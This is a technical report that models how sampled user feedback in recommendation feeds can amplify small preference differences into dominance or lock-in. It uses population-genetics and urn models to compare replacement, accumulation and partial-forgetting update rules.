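# Does Sampled User Feedback Turn Small Preference Differences into Lock-in? Stochastic Models of Exposure and Amplification

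## The feedback loop and a two-option model of it

Many online services decide what to show people based on how people reacted to what they were shown before. Those reactions are only a sample, because not everyone sees a given item and not everyone who sees it responds. The sample also depends on the service's past choices, because people can't like a post they were never shown. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop and have studied it in news feeds, shopping sites, police patrols and the training of language models. This report examines how such a loop affects an initially small difference in preference.

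Suppose a feed has two kinds of post, A and B. Of the people who see an A post, 52% like it; of those who see a B post, 48% do. The feed starts by showing the two equally often, and after each batch of likes it resets the mix to match each kind's share of the likes. Unlike a near-tie in an opinion poll, this one determines what the next batch of people sees.

Real feeds use more signals than likes. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the feed code that X published predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each candidate post, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines them in a weighted score. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes the same feedback loop on video, music and shopping sites, whose operators regularly retrain their recommenders on behaviour that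 earlier recommendations influenced. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) calls engagement ranking a selection environment. Besides any effect on a viewer's beliefs, a ranked feed rewards some messages over others, and people who post learn which messages spread.

The two-option model keeps the selection but leaves out nearly everything else, including personalisation, new posts and changes in viewers' tastes.

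### One round: show, sample, update

The exposure share x is the fraction of all showings that go to A, so B gets 1 − x. The approval probabilities a and b are the chances that a person who sees A or B, respectively, responds positively. In the example, a = 0.52 and b = 0.48.

For each visitor the system picks A with probability x and B otherwise. The visitor likes the post or doesn't. A visit can therefore end with a like for A, which has probability ax, with a like for B, which has probability b(1 − x), or with no like at all. The system ignores the visits without a like and uses the rest to set the next exposure share. Among the likes, the expected fraction that goes to A is

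$$p(x) = \frac{ax}{ax + b(1-x)}.$$

This is the model's response function: the probability that the next positive response goes to A, as a function of A's current share.

Starting from x = 0.5, the formula gives 0.26/(0.26 + 0.24) = 0.52, so after one round A's share of exposure equals its 52% like rate. In the second round, A gets 52% of the showings and 52% of those earn a like, which makes 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.2704 likes per showing overall, while B earns 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.2304. A's expected share of the likes rises to 54.0% because people like A slightly more and slightly more people see it.

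The pattern is easier to follow in odds than in shares. Dividing p(x) by 1 − p(x) cancels the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

If A's share of showings in each round equals its share of likes in the previous round, each round multiplies A's odds of being shown by a/b, here 13/12 or about 1.083. Without random variation, ten rounds multiply those odds by 2.23, raising A's share of showings from 50% to 69%.

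The logarithm of that factor, s = ln(a/b), is the preference advantage, about 0.08 in the example. Population geneticists have long used the same function. Guerrero Montero and Blythe (2023), in *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, write it as x/(x + (1 − x)e^(−s)) and point out that changing the sign of s swaps the two options. They also point out that, random fluctuations aside, a round with advantage s₁ followed by a round with advantage s₂ has the same effect as a single round with advantage s₁ + s₂, so small advantages add up over time.

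The direction and size of the expected step therefore depend on the approval probabilities only through their ratio. Posts that 5.2% and 4.8% of viewers like would drift apart as fast per round as posts that 52% and 48% like, though the feed would need ten times as many showings to collect the same number of likes.

### Why the sample is binomial

The calculation so far concerns averages, and a real round is finite. Suppose a round lasts until N positive responses have come in. With N = 100 and equal exposure, that takes about 200 showings. The exposure share stays put during the round and one visitor's verdict has no influence on another's, so each of the N likes goes to A with the same probability p(x), independently of the others. The number of likes for A, call it K, is then a count of successes in N independent trials with a common success probability, and such a count has a binomial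 distribution:

$$\Pr(K=k) = \binom{N}{k}\,p(x)^k\,(1-p(x))^{N-k}.$$

Biologists use the same model for ancestry. In *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit*, each member of a new generation independently picks a parent from the old one, and a selective advantage makes parents of one type more likely to be picked. In the feed, each like corresponds to a newborn, and the kind of post that was liked corresponds to the parent.

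A's observed share of likes, K/N, has mean p(x) and variance p(1 − p)/N. The random variation around the mean is sampling noise, and in small rounds it often outweighs a preference of this size. With N = 100 and equal exposure, A's expected number of likes is 52, with a standard deviation of 5, and B collects more likes than A in about 31% of rounds. With N = 10,000, the standard deviation of A's share falls to half a percentage point, and B collects more likes in roughly three rounds out of 100,000.

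The binomial formula assumes that the feed picks an option at random for each visitor and that visitors' likes are independent. If the feed instead showed each option exactly 100 times, the standard deviation for the same total of 100 likes would be about 3.5 rather than 5. If visitors copied each other's likes, the noise would typically be larger than the formula gives, as though N were smaller than the number of likes recorded. Guerrero Montero and Blythe make a related point about language change. In concrete models of language use, N depends on the size and structure of the speech community, how long speakers remember what they heard, and how much they produce at a time.

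### Replacement and accumulation

The system can use a round of likes to update the exposure share in more than one way. Under a replacement update, the latest round alone sets the new share, x = K/N. With binomial sampling, this is the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample from the one before it.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies it to public text that language models both learn from and add to. In each generation, newly generated words replace a fraction α of the corpus, and for α = 1 the process is exactly Wright–Fisher with no preference. A word with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M, and under full replacement a word that goes missing once never comes back. An option can disappear from the feed in the same way. Suppose chance has pushed A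 down to 2% of showings. Its expected share of the next 100 likes is 2.2%, and the chance that it gets none, and so disappears, is about 11%, even though people still like it better than B.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats retraining a model on a finite sample of its predecessor's output as the same process, except that trained networks don't copy the sample exactly. In its experiments, generators of text-like sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and they lost variety more slowly than the pure sampling model predicts. A recommender that smooths its estimates may also lose variety more slowly.

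Under an accumulation update, the system adds each round to a running total and sets exposure from that total. Chaney and colleagues use this kind of update in their simulation of repeated retraining. After ten start-up iterations, they retrain each recommender at each of the remaining 90 iterations on all the data gathered so far. If n likes are already on record, a new round of N likes has a weight of N/(n + N) in the new share, so the first rounds move the share a good deal and later ones hardly at all.

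The table compares the two rules for a = 0.52 and b = 0.48. Under both rules, the options start with equal exposure and users give 100 likes per round. The accumulation rule starts with 50 likes on record for each option. The figures leave out sampling noise.

| Rounds completed | A's exposure share, replacement | A's exposure share, accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 51.7% |
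| 5 | 59.9% | 52.9% |
| 10 | 69.0% | 54.0% |

Both columns use the same people, preference and response function, so the gap between them comes entirely from how long old likes continue to count.

Probability theorists model accumulation with an urn of coloured balls. In the basic version, the Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) adapts the urn to a police force with one officer and two neighbourhoods. The balls are records of past incidents, and the colour of the drawn ball determines which neighbourhood the officer visits that day. Another ball of that colour is added only if the officer discovers a crime there. The same urn describes the feed if a showing replaces the patrol and a like replaces the discovered crime. The fraction of A balls is then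 x.

Many draws add no ball, which would complicate the analysis, so Ensign and colleagues consider only the draws that do. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and discovery rates λ_A and λ_B, the next added ball is an A ball with probability n_Aλ_A/(n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B). This is p(x) with the discovery rates in place of a and b. In *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, Franchini (2025) reviews urns in which the chance of the next colour can be any function of the current share. Franchini finds the same expression in several other places, including a model of a gambler who chooses between two slot machines in proportion to past winnings. Franchini also stresses that time in the urn model is measured in additions, not visits. We therefore can't tell from a result about what happens after a thousand likes alone how many showings that took.

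The number of balls in the urn at the start strongly affects how far each like shifts the shares. With one ball of each colour, a single like for A raises its share from a half to two thirds, whereas with 50 of each it raises the share to 50.5%. Exposure is proportional to share because the system draws a single ball. If it drew three balls and showed the option with the majority, it would favour the leading colour beyond its share, even if people liked both options equally.

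All of these rules count approvals, which depend on both how much people like an option and how often they see it. Suppose people approve of A 52% of the time they see it and B 48% of the time, but B gets 900 of 1,000 showings and A gets the other 100. B can expect 432 approvals and A only 52, so B's count is about eight times as high even though people approve of A at a higher rate. A system that divided approvals by showings would estimate those rates and remove B's exposure advantage from the comparison.

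### What lock-in can mean

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies the loop between language models and their users. It describes lock-in as a state in which some set of ideas or beliefs holds "a dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives become marginal or vanish. Its formal definition is stricter and requires irreversible entrenchment. For the two-option model, it helps to consider dominance, persistence and irreversibility separately, since a loop can have one without the others.

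Dominance means that an option's exposure share approaches one, though people may still occasionally see and like the other. Fixation means that one option takes everything and the other never returns. Franchini makes this distinction for urns. When the two colours gain new balls at unequal rates but exposure stays proportional to share, the better-rewarded colour's share tends to one, while balls of the other colour keep arriving indefinitely. An exposure rule that rises more steeply with popularity can permanently shut out the other colour. Under a replacement update with finite rounds and no new supply, one option eventually reaches fixation.

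Long persistence is weaker than either in principle, but it can be just as final in practice. Suppose B starts with 900 of the 1,000 likes on record. Under a replacement update without noise, A needs 28 rounds to draw level, or 2,800 likes at 100 per round. Under accumulation, the expected change in A's share from one more like is about (p(x) − x)/n. Summing these changes from x = 0.1 to x = 0.5 shows that the natural logarithm of n has to rise by about 27. The loop reduces B's lead the whole time, but A would draw level only after about 500 trillion likes, which would take longer than a human lifetime.

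It also matters which option takes over. If A does, the loop has exaggerated a real preference, and likes per 100 showings rise from 50 to 52. If B does, chance in the sampling or a head start has outweighed that preference, and likes fall to 48. Both changes are small, but the harm to people who wanted the losing option could be larger. It depends on how much the two audiences overlap, which the model leaves out. If everybody likes exactly one of the two kinds of post, A's takeover leaves 48% of viewers with nothing they like. If everyone who likes B also likes A, A's takeover deprives nobody of everything they like.

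Research on richer models has only partly settled how often chance determines the winner. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses models that train on their own output while their users' tastes shift. It lists as an open question how random exposure changes the probability of ending in one "lock-in basin" or another, where a basin is a set of starting points that lead to the same outcome.

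Researchers have defended three answers for the simple loop. The first is that small leads grow into near-certain dominance, because a constant advantage multiplies the odds each round. The second is that early leads persist without growing much, because each new response counts for less as the record grows. The third is that the loop corrects itself, either because people keep judging the options for themselves or because the system allocates a fraction of exposure, the exploration rate ε, without using past feedback. Each answer can be right for some loops, depending on how long old feedback counts, how steeply exposure rises with popularity, and whether people's judgements stay independent of what the system shows them.

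## The view that small leads grow into near-certain dominance

The case for this view rests on compounding. Under a replacement update, each round multiplies A's odds of being shown by a/b, however large those odds have already become. Without noise, A moves from a share x₀ to a share x₁ in

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\left[\ln\frac{x_1}{1-x_1} - \ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\right]$$

rounds. In the example, going from 50% to 99% takes 58 rounds, since ln 99 is 4.595 and 4.595/0.0800 is 57.4. Going from 10% to 99% takes 85, so a nine-to-one head start for B costs A fewer than 30 extra rounds.

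On this view, a weaker preference delays dominance but does not prevent it. If people liked A 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%, a difference that a poll of a thousand people would usually fail to detect, s would be 0.02 and A would need 230 rounds to reach 99% from an even start. The argument assumes that approval rates stay constant and that the service discards each batch of feedback after using it once.

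It also ignores sampling noise. Adding noise makes takeover more certain, because one option then disappears even when people have no preference. But the option that disappears may be the one people like more.

### Takeover by chance alone

Suppose people like A and B equally, so that a = b. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, compare this case to flipping a biased coin. Someone flips the coin a batch of times, estimates its bias from the results, then flips a new coin with that bias, and so on. Eventually a batch comes up all heads or all tails, and every later batch has the same result. In the feed, the coin's bias is A's exposure share and each flip is a like.

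Blythe and McKane, in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, give a short proof of how often each side wins. If a = b, A's expected share after a round equals its share before the round, so its expected final share equals its starting share. Because A's final share is either one or zero, its expected final share is also its probability of winning. An option that starts with 10% of exposure therefore takes everything in 10% of runs. The leader wins more often only because it starts closer to a share of one. Exposure in proportion to likes gives it no additional advantage, though a majority rule would.

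The mixture can't last because x(1 − x), which is largest when the two options share exposure equally and zero when one has it all, shrinks on average. The variance of A's next share is x(1 − x)/N, so the expected value of x(1 − x) falls by a fraction 1/N each round. With 100 likes per round, it halves in about 69 rounds. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, derives the same exponential decay for genetic variation and shows how slow it is in large populations. With a million people and 20-year generations, chance alone would take 28 million years to halve the variation. The paper's simulations start with two equally common gene variants. Every run with N = 10 ends with one variant gone, as do some runs with N = 100, but no run with a larger population loses a variant in the period plotted.

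The average time to takeover has a simple formula. Runge, Liehrmann and Spinga (2022), in *Exponential Integral Solutions for Fixation Time in Wright-Fisher Model With Selection*, recover it as the limiting case of no preference:

$$T(x) = -2N\left[x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\right].$$

If the two options start even, one takes over after 2N ln 2 rounds on average, or about 1.39N. If one starts with a 10% share, the average is about 0.65N rounds, and the smaller option disappears nine times out of ten.

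Researchers have used this kind of chance takeover to explain popularity in general. In *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, Evans and Giometto (2011) simulate people who at each step copy the previous choice of someone picked at random or, with a small probability, choose something new. No choice is better than any other, yet some become far more popular. They report that such models reproduce some features of data on Neolithic pottery, music charts, baby names, patents and dog breeds. Blythe and McKane describe a language model in which each remembered use of a word or sound displaces an older memory. They think new dialects could settle on one variant within a human generation entirely by chance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) likewise interprets the loss of diversity in language models trained on their own output as fixation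 by chance.

These fits are weaker evidence for chance than they look. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, tested the chance explanation on a complete set of Australian baby names. They calculated how many names would be given to one baby, two babies, and so on over a long period if parents had no preference between names. The popular names matched the prediction, but the full data, including rare names, did not. A model in which parents are biased against novel names reproduced the whole distribution. A study of the popular names alone could therefore have missed this bias.

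Popularity in the copying model is also temporary, because new options keep arriving. In one of Evans and Giometto's simulations, 100,000 people choose something new with probability 0.12% at each step, and the chart of the 200 most popular items has about 12 entries and exits per step. No new options arrive in the two-option feed, so a takeover is permanent unless the service reserves some exposure for exploration.

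### Kimura's formula: how often the preferred option wins

When people do prefer A, the preference pushes A's share up while noise moves it both ways. In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962), the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how often the favoured side wins. He started from the fact that only the current share affects future shares.

Let u(x) be the probability that A eventually takes everything when its share is now x. One round changes the share by a random amount Δ. The probability of winning now must equal the average probability of winning after that round:

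$$u(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x+\Delta)\right].$$

If the changes are small, a Taylor expansion of the right-hand side to second order leaves

$$M\,u'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}V\,u''(x) = 0,$$

where M is the mean of Δ and V its variance. For a small preference, M is close to s·x(1 − x). At x = 0.5 that gives 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, which is the two-point gain that A makes in the first round. V is close to x(1 − x)/N. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both and cancels:

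$$u''(x) + 2Ns\,u'(x) = 0.$$

So the slope of u is proportional to e^(−2Nsx). Integrating, and using the fact that A can't win from a share of zero and has already won at a share of one, gives

$$u(x) = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsx}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

Kimura's version has 4Ns where this one has 2Ns, because N animals or plants with two copies of each gene carry 2N copies, whereas each like counts once. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (2023) gives the single-copy form, which requires N to be large and s to be small.

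From an even start, the formula simplifies to odds of e^(Ns) that A wins, which equals (a/b)^N, or (13/12)^N in the example. With N = 10, those odds are 2.23 to 1, and B wins about 31% of the time. With N = 50, they are 55 to 1, and B wins 1.8% of the time. With N = 100, they are about 3,000 to 1, and B wins 0.03% of the time.

The case N = 2 is small enough to check by hand. From an even start, both likes go to A with probability 0.52² = 0.2704 and both go to B with probability 0.48² = 0.2304. Any other round leaves the shares even, and the contest starts again. The odds are therefore 0.2704 to 0.2304, or (13/12)², exactly as in the formula, even though two likes is hardly a large sample. (Runge and colleagues define s as a/b − 1, which would be 0.083 here. With that value the formula puts B's chance at N = 50 at 1.5% instead of 1.8%.)

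N and s appear in the formula only as a product. Runge and colleagues complain that most papers discuss the two separately and overlook this. In the feed, a preference half as strong therefore needs batches twice as large to give A the same chance of winning. For A to win 99% of the time from an even start, the service needs 58 likes per round with approval rates of 52% and 48%, and 230 with 50.5% and 49.5%. These numbers match the rounds needed to reach a 99% share without noise, calculated above, because both calculations count how many factors of a/b it takes to reach odds of 99 to 1.

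A head start for B matters much more once there is noise. If A starts with 10% of exposure and N = 50, the formula gives

$$u(0.1) = \frac{1-e^{-0.80}}{1-e^{-8.0}} \approx 0.55.$$

A would certainly have won in 85 rounds without noise, but with noise it loses about 45% of the time. Its expected number of likes in the first round is only 5.4, so a few unlucky rounds can eliminate it. The preference still helps, since A would lose 90% of the time if a = b. With the same 10% start, A loses about 20% of the time when N = 100 and 0.03% of the time when N = 500.

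Those last comparisons keep A's starting share fixed, so A begins with more likes when N is larger. A new kind of post might instead begin with one like, whatever the size of the batch. *Diffusion approximations in population genetics and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2021) gives the classical formula for that start:

$$u(1/N) = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

As N grows, the denominator approaches one and A's chance approaches 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%. Geneticists have known since the 1920s that a new favourable mutation survives with a probability of roughly 2s, and Kimura derived this as a special case. So a better option that enters the feed with one like disappears about 85% of the time, even if every round collects a million likes. Starting with ten likes would cut that risk to 20%, and starting with 29 would cut it to 1%.

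### What the size of a round changes

The number of likes per round strongly affects which option wins and determines how fast chance alone can remove an option. It does not affect how fast a real preference compounds. From an even start, A's expected share after one round is 52% whether the round has 10 likes or 10 million.

Both options in the table start with equal exposure. B's chance of winning comes from Kimura's formula and the average times come from Runge and colleagues' formulas, with s = 0.08 where people prefer A. The last column assumes a feed that collects 10,000 likes a day.

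| Likes per round (N) | Chance that B takes over | Rounds to takeover, no preference | Rounds to takeover, 0.52 against 0.48 | Time to takeover, 0.52 against 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 14 | 13 | 19 minutes |
| 50 | 1.8% | 69 | 37 | 4.5 hours |
| 100 | 0.03% | 139 | 44 | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1,386 | 71 | 7 days |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 13,863 | 99 | 99 days |

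With 10 likes per round, the preference hardly shortens the contest, because random noise ends it before the preference has compounded much. With 10,000 likes per round, the preference drives almost all of the change, and the contest ends about 140 times sooner than it would by chance alone. Takeover still needs more rounds as N grows, because B disappears only when it gets no likes in a whole round, and B's share must be smaller for that to happen in a larger round. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 30 rounds.

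The times in the first two rows are rough. Runge and colleagues tested their formulas against simulations with N between 100 and 1,000. The typical error in the average time until either side wins was below 1% when N was at least 300. At N = 100 the errors varied widely. In the worst case, which combined a strong preference with a start near zero, the formula for the time until the favoured option dies out gave 10.2 rounds, while the simulation gave 8.7.

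Larger rounds make the preferred option more likely to win, but they also delay its dominance. The delay appears in the last column of the table but not in the number of rounds. A feed with 10,000 likes a day completes 100 rounds a day if N = 100 but only one if N = 10,000. A's odds grow by a factor of 13/12 per round in both cases, which means about every 15 minutes with the smaller rounds and once a day with the larger ones. Larger rounds delay chance takeovers much more. These take about 1.39N rounds of N likes each, or 1.39N² likes in total. That is 13,900 likes for N = 100 and 139 million for N = 10,000, which would take 38 years at 10,000 likes a day.

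N is the number of likes used for each update, so these results don't depend directly on how many users a service has. A service with a billion users that updates exposure after every 50 likes has N = 50, and so does a service that keeps a separate mix for each small community and updates each mix after 50 likes from that community. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* likewise defines population size for retrained models as the size of the sample on which the new model trains.

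A large N also protects the preferred option less if preferences swing from round to round. Kimura showed that a gene which is favourable on average may disappear even from a large population if its advantage varies randomly between generations. In the feed, weekday and weekend audiences might differ, or a news event might briefly make one kind of post more appealing. Suppose ln(a/b) still averages 0.08 but varies independently between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.8, so that one kind of post is often twice as popular as the other. If we treat an option as lost once its odds fall to 1/N, a random-walk estimate for N = 10,000 gives B roughly a one in ten chance of taking over from an even start. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance is about one in ten thousand, so the swings have to be large to matter much.

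### Short histories and a model of YouTube

The replacement update discards a whole batch at once, but a system can also discard old data gradually. Blythe and McKane describe Patrick Moran's variant of the Wright–Fisher model, in which one new individual at a time replaces a randomly chosen old one. The corresponding feed would keep a record of N likes and overwrite a random entry whenever a new like came in.

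B, the less preferred option, wins more often in this feed than in one that replaces N likes at a time. Each new like can raise A's count by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, and the odds of a step up rather than a step down are always a to b, or 13 to 12. The contest is therefore a gambler's ruin problem, and from an even start A's odds of winning are (13/12)^(N/2). With a record of 50 likes, B wins about 12% of the time, compared with 1.8% under batch replacement, because luck now affects how long each like stays on record as well as which option gets the next one. The record has to be twice as long to match the reliability of batch replacement.

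*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) applies a similar idea to a video recommender. In the model, the system stores a history of the last ten videos a user watched. If three of the ten are of type B, the next recommendation is a B video with probability 30%. The user always watches what the system recommends, and the new video replaces the oldest one in the history. Users have no preferences in this model, so it corresponds to a = b with a separate feed for each person.

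The simulation has 100 users and 1,000 videos, of which 100 are of type B. Each user's history starts with ten videos chosen at random. The chance that a history contains no B videos is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and in the simulation 31 users start that way. The system never recommends a B video to them. The other users' histories drift until they also contain only one type, so every user ends up seeing either only B videos or none.

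Le Merrer and colleagues call the all-B outcome a rabbit hole. Under the rule for chance takeovers, about ten users in a hundred should end up there, regardless of their tastes. The starting histories are random samples of the catalogue, so a user's average chance of ending with only B videos equals B's 10% share of the catalogue.

Giving these users a slight preference would not change much. Suppose a user starts with five videos of each type, and their chances of accepting an A or a B recommendation are in the ratio 52 to 48. The videos in the history are on average 5.5 steps old, so the model behaves like a feed with batches of 5.5 rather than ten. Kimura's formula with N = 5.5 then gives the less preferred type about a 39% chance of taking over. A personal feed with such a short memory would very quickly lead many people to the type they like less.

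Le Merrer and colleagues also used automated accounts to collect data from YouTube in February and March 2022, and the results only partly fit the model. Some of these accounts watched 20 videos in a row from popular children's channels. Before they watched any, about 94% of the videos on their welcome page were not available on YouTube's children's service. That share dropped sharply within the first three videos, faster than it would if recommendations followed a ten-video average, but then levelled off at about 42%. In the model, an account that has watched ten children's videos gets only children's videos.

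Because a script chose the videos, this experiment tested how the recommender responds to a viewing history, not whether the whole feedback loop reinforces itself. In a second experiment, the accounts followed YouTube's autoplay suggestions, and Le Merrer and colleagues measured how closely each account's recommendations resembled those that new accounts receive. Accounts that started on a children's video diverged from new accounts almost at once, but only about 45% of those that started on one far-right channel had diverged after two videos. The researchers suspect that YouTube avoids autoplaying extreme content. If so, the platform was using a rule other than past viewing, and a model with one response function for all types of video would miss it. The researchers describe their model as an extreme case and note that real users also choose videos for themselves.

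### The assumption that old feedback stops counting

All the takeovers in this section happen in models where past events count only temporarily. In the batch model a like counts for one round, in the YouTube model a video counts for ten recommendations, and in Moran's variant a like counts until another one overwrites it. Crutchfield and Whalen call the batch process memoryless because the next round depends on the past only through the current share.

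Forgetting keeps each round's effect on exposure at full strength, so A's odds grow by the same factor in round 50 as in round 1. It also keeps the noise at full strength, because an unusual batch replaces the record instead of being averaged into it. Replacing only part of the record each round weakens both effects. Riis shows that replacing a fraction α of a text corpus multiplies the variance of each step by α². As long as α stays fixed, a real preference still compounds without limit, but more slowly.

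The situation changes under an accumulation update, where each new round counts for less even if people prefer A as much as ever.

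## The view that early leads persist without growing

Once a service that keeps every like has recorded a million, one more like for A raises A's share by only about 0.00005 percentage points. On this view, the share therefore settles near where the first few hundred likes put it. Chance can create a lead, but the feedback loop then does little to enlarge or remove it.

### Equal preferences: the long run of Pólya's urn

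If people like both options equally, the accumulation update is a Pólya urn. A's expected share stays constant, as it does under replacement, but the random changes get smaller as likes accumulate. When n likes are on record, the next one changes the share by a random amount with a variance of roughly x(1 − x)/n². These variances shrink so fast that all future changes together add a variance of at most x(1 − x)/(n + 1), however long the feed runs. Under replacement, each round adds x(1 − x)/N until one option is gone.

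Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, proved a general version of this contrast. Suppose a = b and each new response gets some weight in the updated share. If the squares of the weights add up to infinity, as they do for constant weights, one option always ends up with the entire share. If they add up to a finite number, as they do for weights of 1/n, the share can settle somewhere in between.

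In Pólya's urn the final share is random, and its distribution depends only on the initial counts, or seeds. With n_A likes for A and n_B for B at the start, it has a Beta distribution, whose density is

$$f(x) \propto x^{n_A-1}(1-x)^{n_B-1}.$$

With one like for each option, this density is flat, so every final share is equally likely and one option ends with more than 90% of exposure in a fifth of runs. Final shares vary much less with larger seeds. If A starts with 52 likes and B with 48, A's final share has a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5 points, so it usually ends between 42% and 62%. A stays ahead in about 66% of runs. With 520 and 480, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and A stays ahead in about 90% of runs. In both cases, the chance that either option ends above 90% is practically zero.

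Leads of four likes in a hundred and forty in a thousand both give A 52% of exposure, but only the first is fairly easy to lose. Neither tends to grow. Under replacement, by contrast, when a feed starts at 52%, A ends up with all the exposure in 52% of runs and none in the other 48%.

An observer who sees only the likes can't tell such a lead from a real preference. Franchini notes that an urn with one ball of each colour produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as picking a coin's bias uniformly at random and then flipping that coin forever. A feed in which A's share has stayed around 70% for a million likes looks exactly like one in which 70% of independent likes go to A because people prefer it. To separate the two explanations, the service would need data on how often it showed each option, or would have to restart the feed and see whether A's share settled at 70% again.

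### Unequal preferences: certain dominance, at an impractical speed

When people prefer A, theory supports the opposing view. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, study clinical trials that use an urn to assign patients to one of two treatments. Each good outcome adds balls of the corresponding colour, so later patients are more likely to get the treatment that has worked better. If one treatment is better on average, however slightly, its share of patients tends to one with probability one. May and Flournoy regard this as an ethical advantage, since fewer patients receive the inferior treatment. The better treatment dominates without reaching fixation, because the inferior one never disappears.

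The speed follows from a short calculation. Let A and B now stand for the numbers of likes on record. Per showing, A's count grows on average by aA/(A + B) and B's by bB/(A + B). In proportion to its size, A's count therefore grows a/b times as fast as B's:

$$\frac{dA}{A} = \frac{a}{b}\,\frac{dB}{B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A \propto B^{a/b}.$$

May and Flournoy proved that this relation holds despite the noise. The ratio of A to B^(a/b) converges to a positive constant, which differs from run to run because early chance events determine it.

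In the example, a/b is 13/12. If the options start with equal counts, multiplying B's count by r multiplies A's by r^(13/12), and the odds in favour of A rise to r^(1/12). A reaches 99% of exposure when the odds reach 99. By then B's count has grown by a factor of 99¹², A's by 99¹³, or nearly 10²⁶, and the total record by about 4 × 10²⁵. A feed that starts with 100 likes and collects 10,000 a day would need around 10²¹ years. Under replacement with 100 likes per round, the same feed needs 58 rounds, or 14 hours.

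A's share of exposure does grow in the meantime, but each further gain takes more likes than the one before. Extending the earlier calculation, with rounds of 100 likes and no noise, gives A 58% of exposure after 100 rounds, 67% after 10,000 and 78% after ten million. At 10,000 likes a day, those rounds take one day, 100 days and 274 years. May and Flournoy's exponent for the weaker option's share is b/a − 1, which is −1/13 here, so once B's share is small, halving it again takes 2¹³, or about 8,200, times as many likes.

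The size of the preference matters much more than under replacement. From an even start, the record has to grow by a factor of 50 × 99^(b/(a − b)) before A reaches 99%. If people like A twice as often as B, that factor is about 5,000, which a busy feed could reach in weeks or months. If the preference is 52% to 48%, the exponent is 12, and if it is 50.5% to 49.5%, the exponent is 49.5. May and Flournoy likewise cite simulations in which their design is a viable alternative to a standard trial when the treatments differ moderately or greatly.

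Early luck can also keep the wrong option, B, in front for a long time. Treating the two counts as separately growing populations gives the chance that B still leads. If each option starts with 50 likes, B leads in about 17% of runs when the record reaches 1,000 likes and in 3% when it reaches 10,000. If each starts with one like, B still leads in about a quarter of runs after a million likes.

May and Flournoy's theorem shows that A dominates with probability one, but only in the limit as the number of patients goes to infinity. When the preference is weak and the service never discards old feedback, this limit is a poor guide to what users will see. Over any real period, early leads are better described as persisting, with a slow drift towards the preferred option.

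### Partial forgetting

Few services would choose either extreme. A common compromise keeps a running average in which old feedback fades. After each round of N likes, of which K go to A, the system sets

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\frac{K}{N},$$

where η, a number between zero and one, is the weight of the latest sample. Setting η = 1 gives back the replacement update. With η = 0.1, a round counts for 10% of the share at first, 9% one round later and 3.9% after nine rounds.

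*Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr and Zheng, 2019) analyses the same rule in a family of search algorithms. These algorithms store a probability for each bit of a solution, draw sample solutions, and shift the probabilities towards the best samples. If a bit does not affect a solution's quality, its probability behaves like A's share when a = b. Its variance per round is η²x(1 − x)/N in the notation used here.

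Compared with replacement, a weight η below one therefore multiplies the expected change per round by η, to about ηs·x(1 − x), and the variance by η². Kimura's takeover formula depends only on the ratio of expected change to variance, which is now 1/η times as large, so N in the formula becomes N/η. Because the expected change per round is smaller, the number of rounds also grows by a factor of about 1/η.

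With N = 10 and η = 0.1, the feed is as reliable as one that replaces 100 likes at a time. B's chance of taking over from an even start falls from 31% to about 0.03%. Without noise, A takes about 590 rounds to go from 50% to 99%, slightly more than ten times as many as under replacement.

| Update rule | Chance that B takes over | Rounds from 50% to 99% | Likes from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
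| Replacement, N = 10 | 31% | 58 | 580 |
| Partial forgetting, N = 10, η = 0.1 | 0.03% | 590 | 5,900 |
| Replacement, N = 100 | 0.03% | 58 | 5,800 |
| Accumulation, N = 1, 50 likes each at the start | 0 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The last two columns leave out noise. Partial forgetting and a tenfold larger batch require almost the same number of likes. In both cases, the result depends on how many likes effectively determine the current share, and a service can raise that number by waiting longer between updates or making smaller ones.

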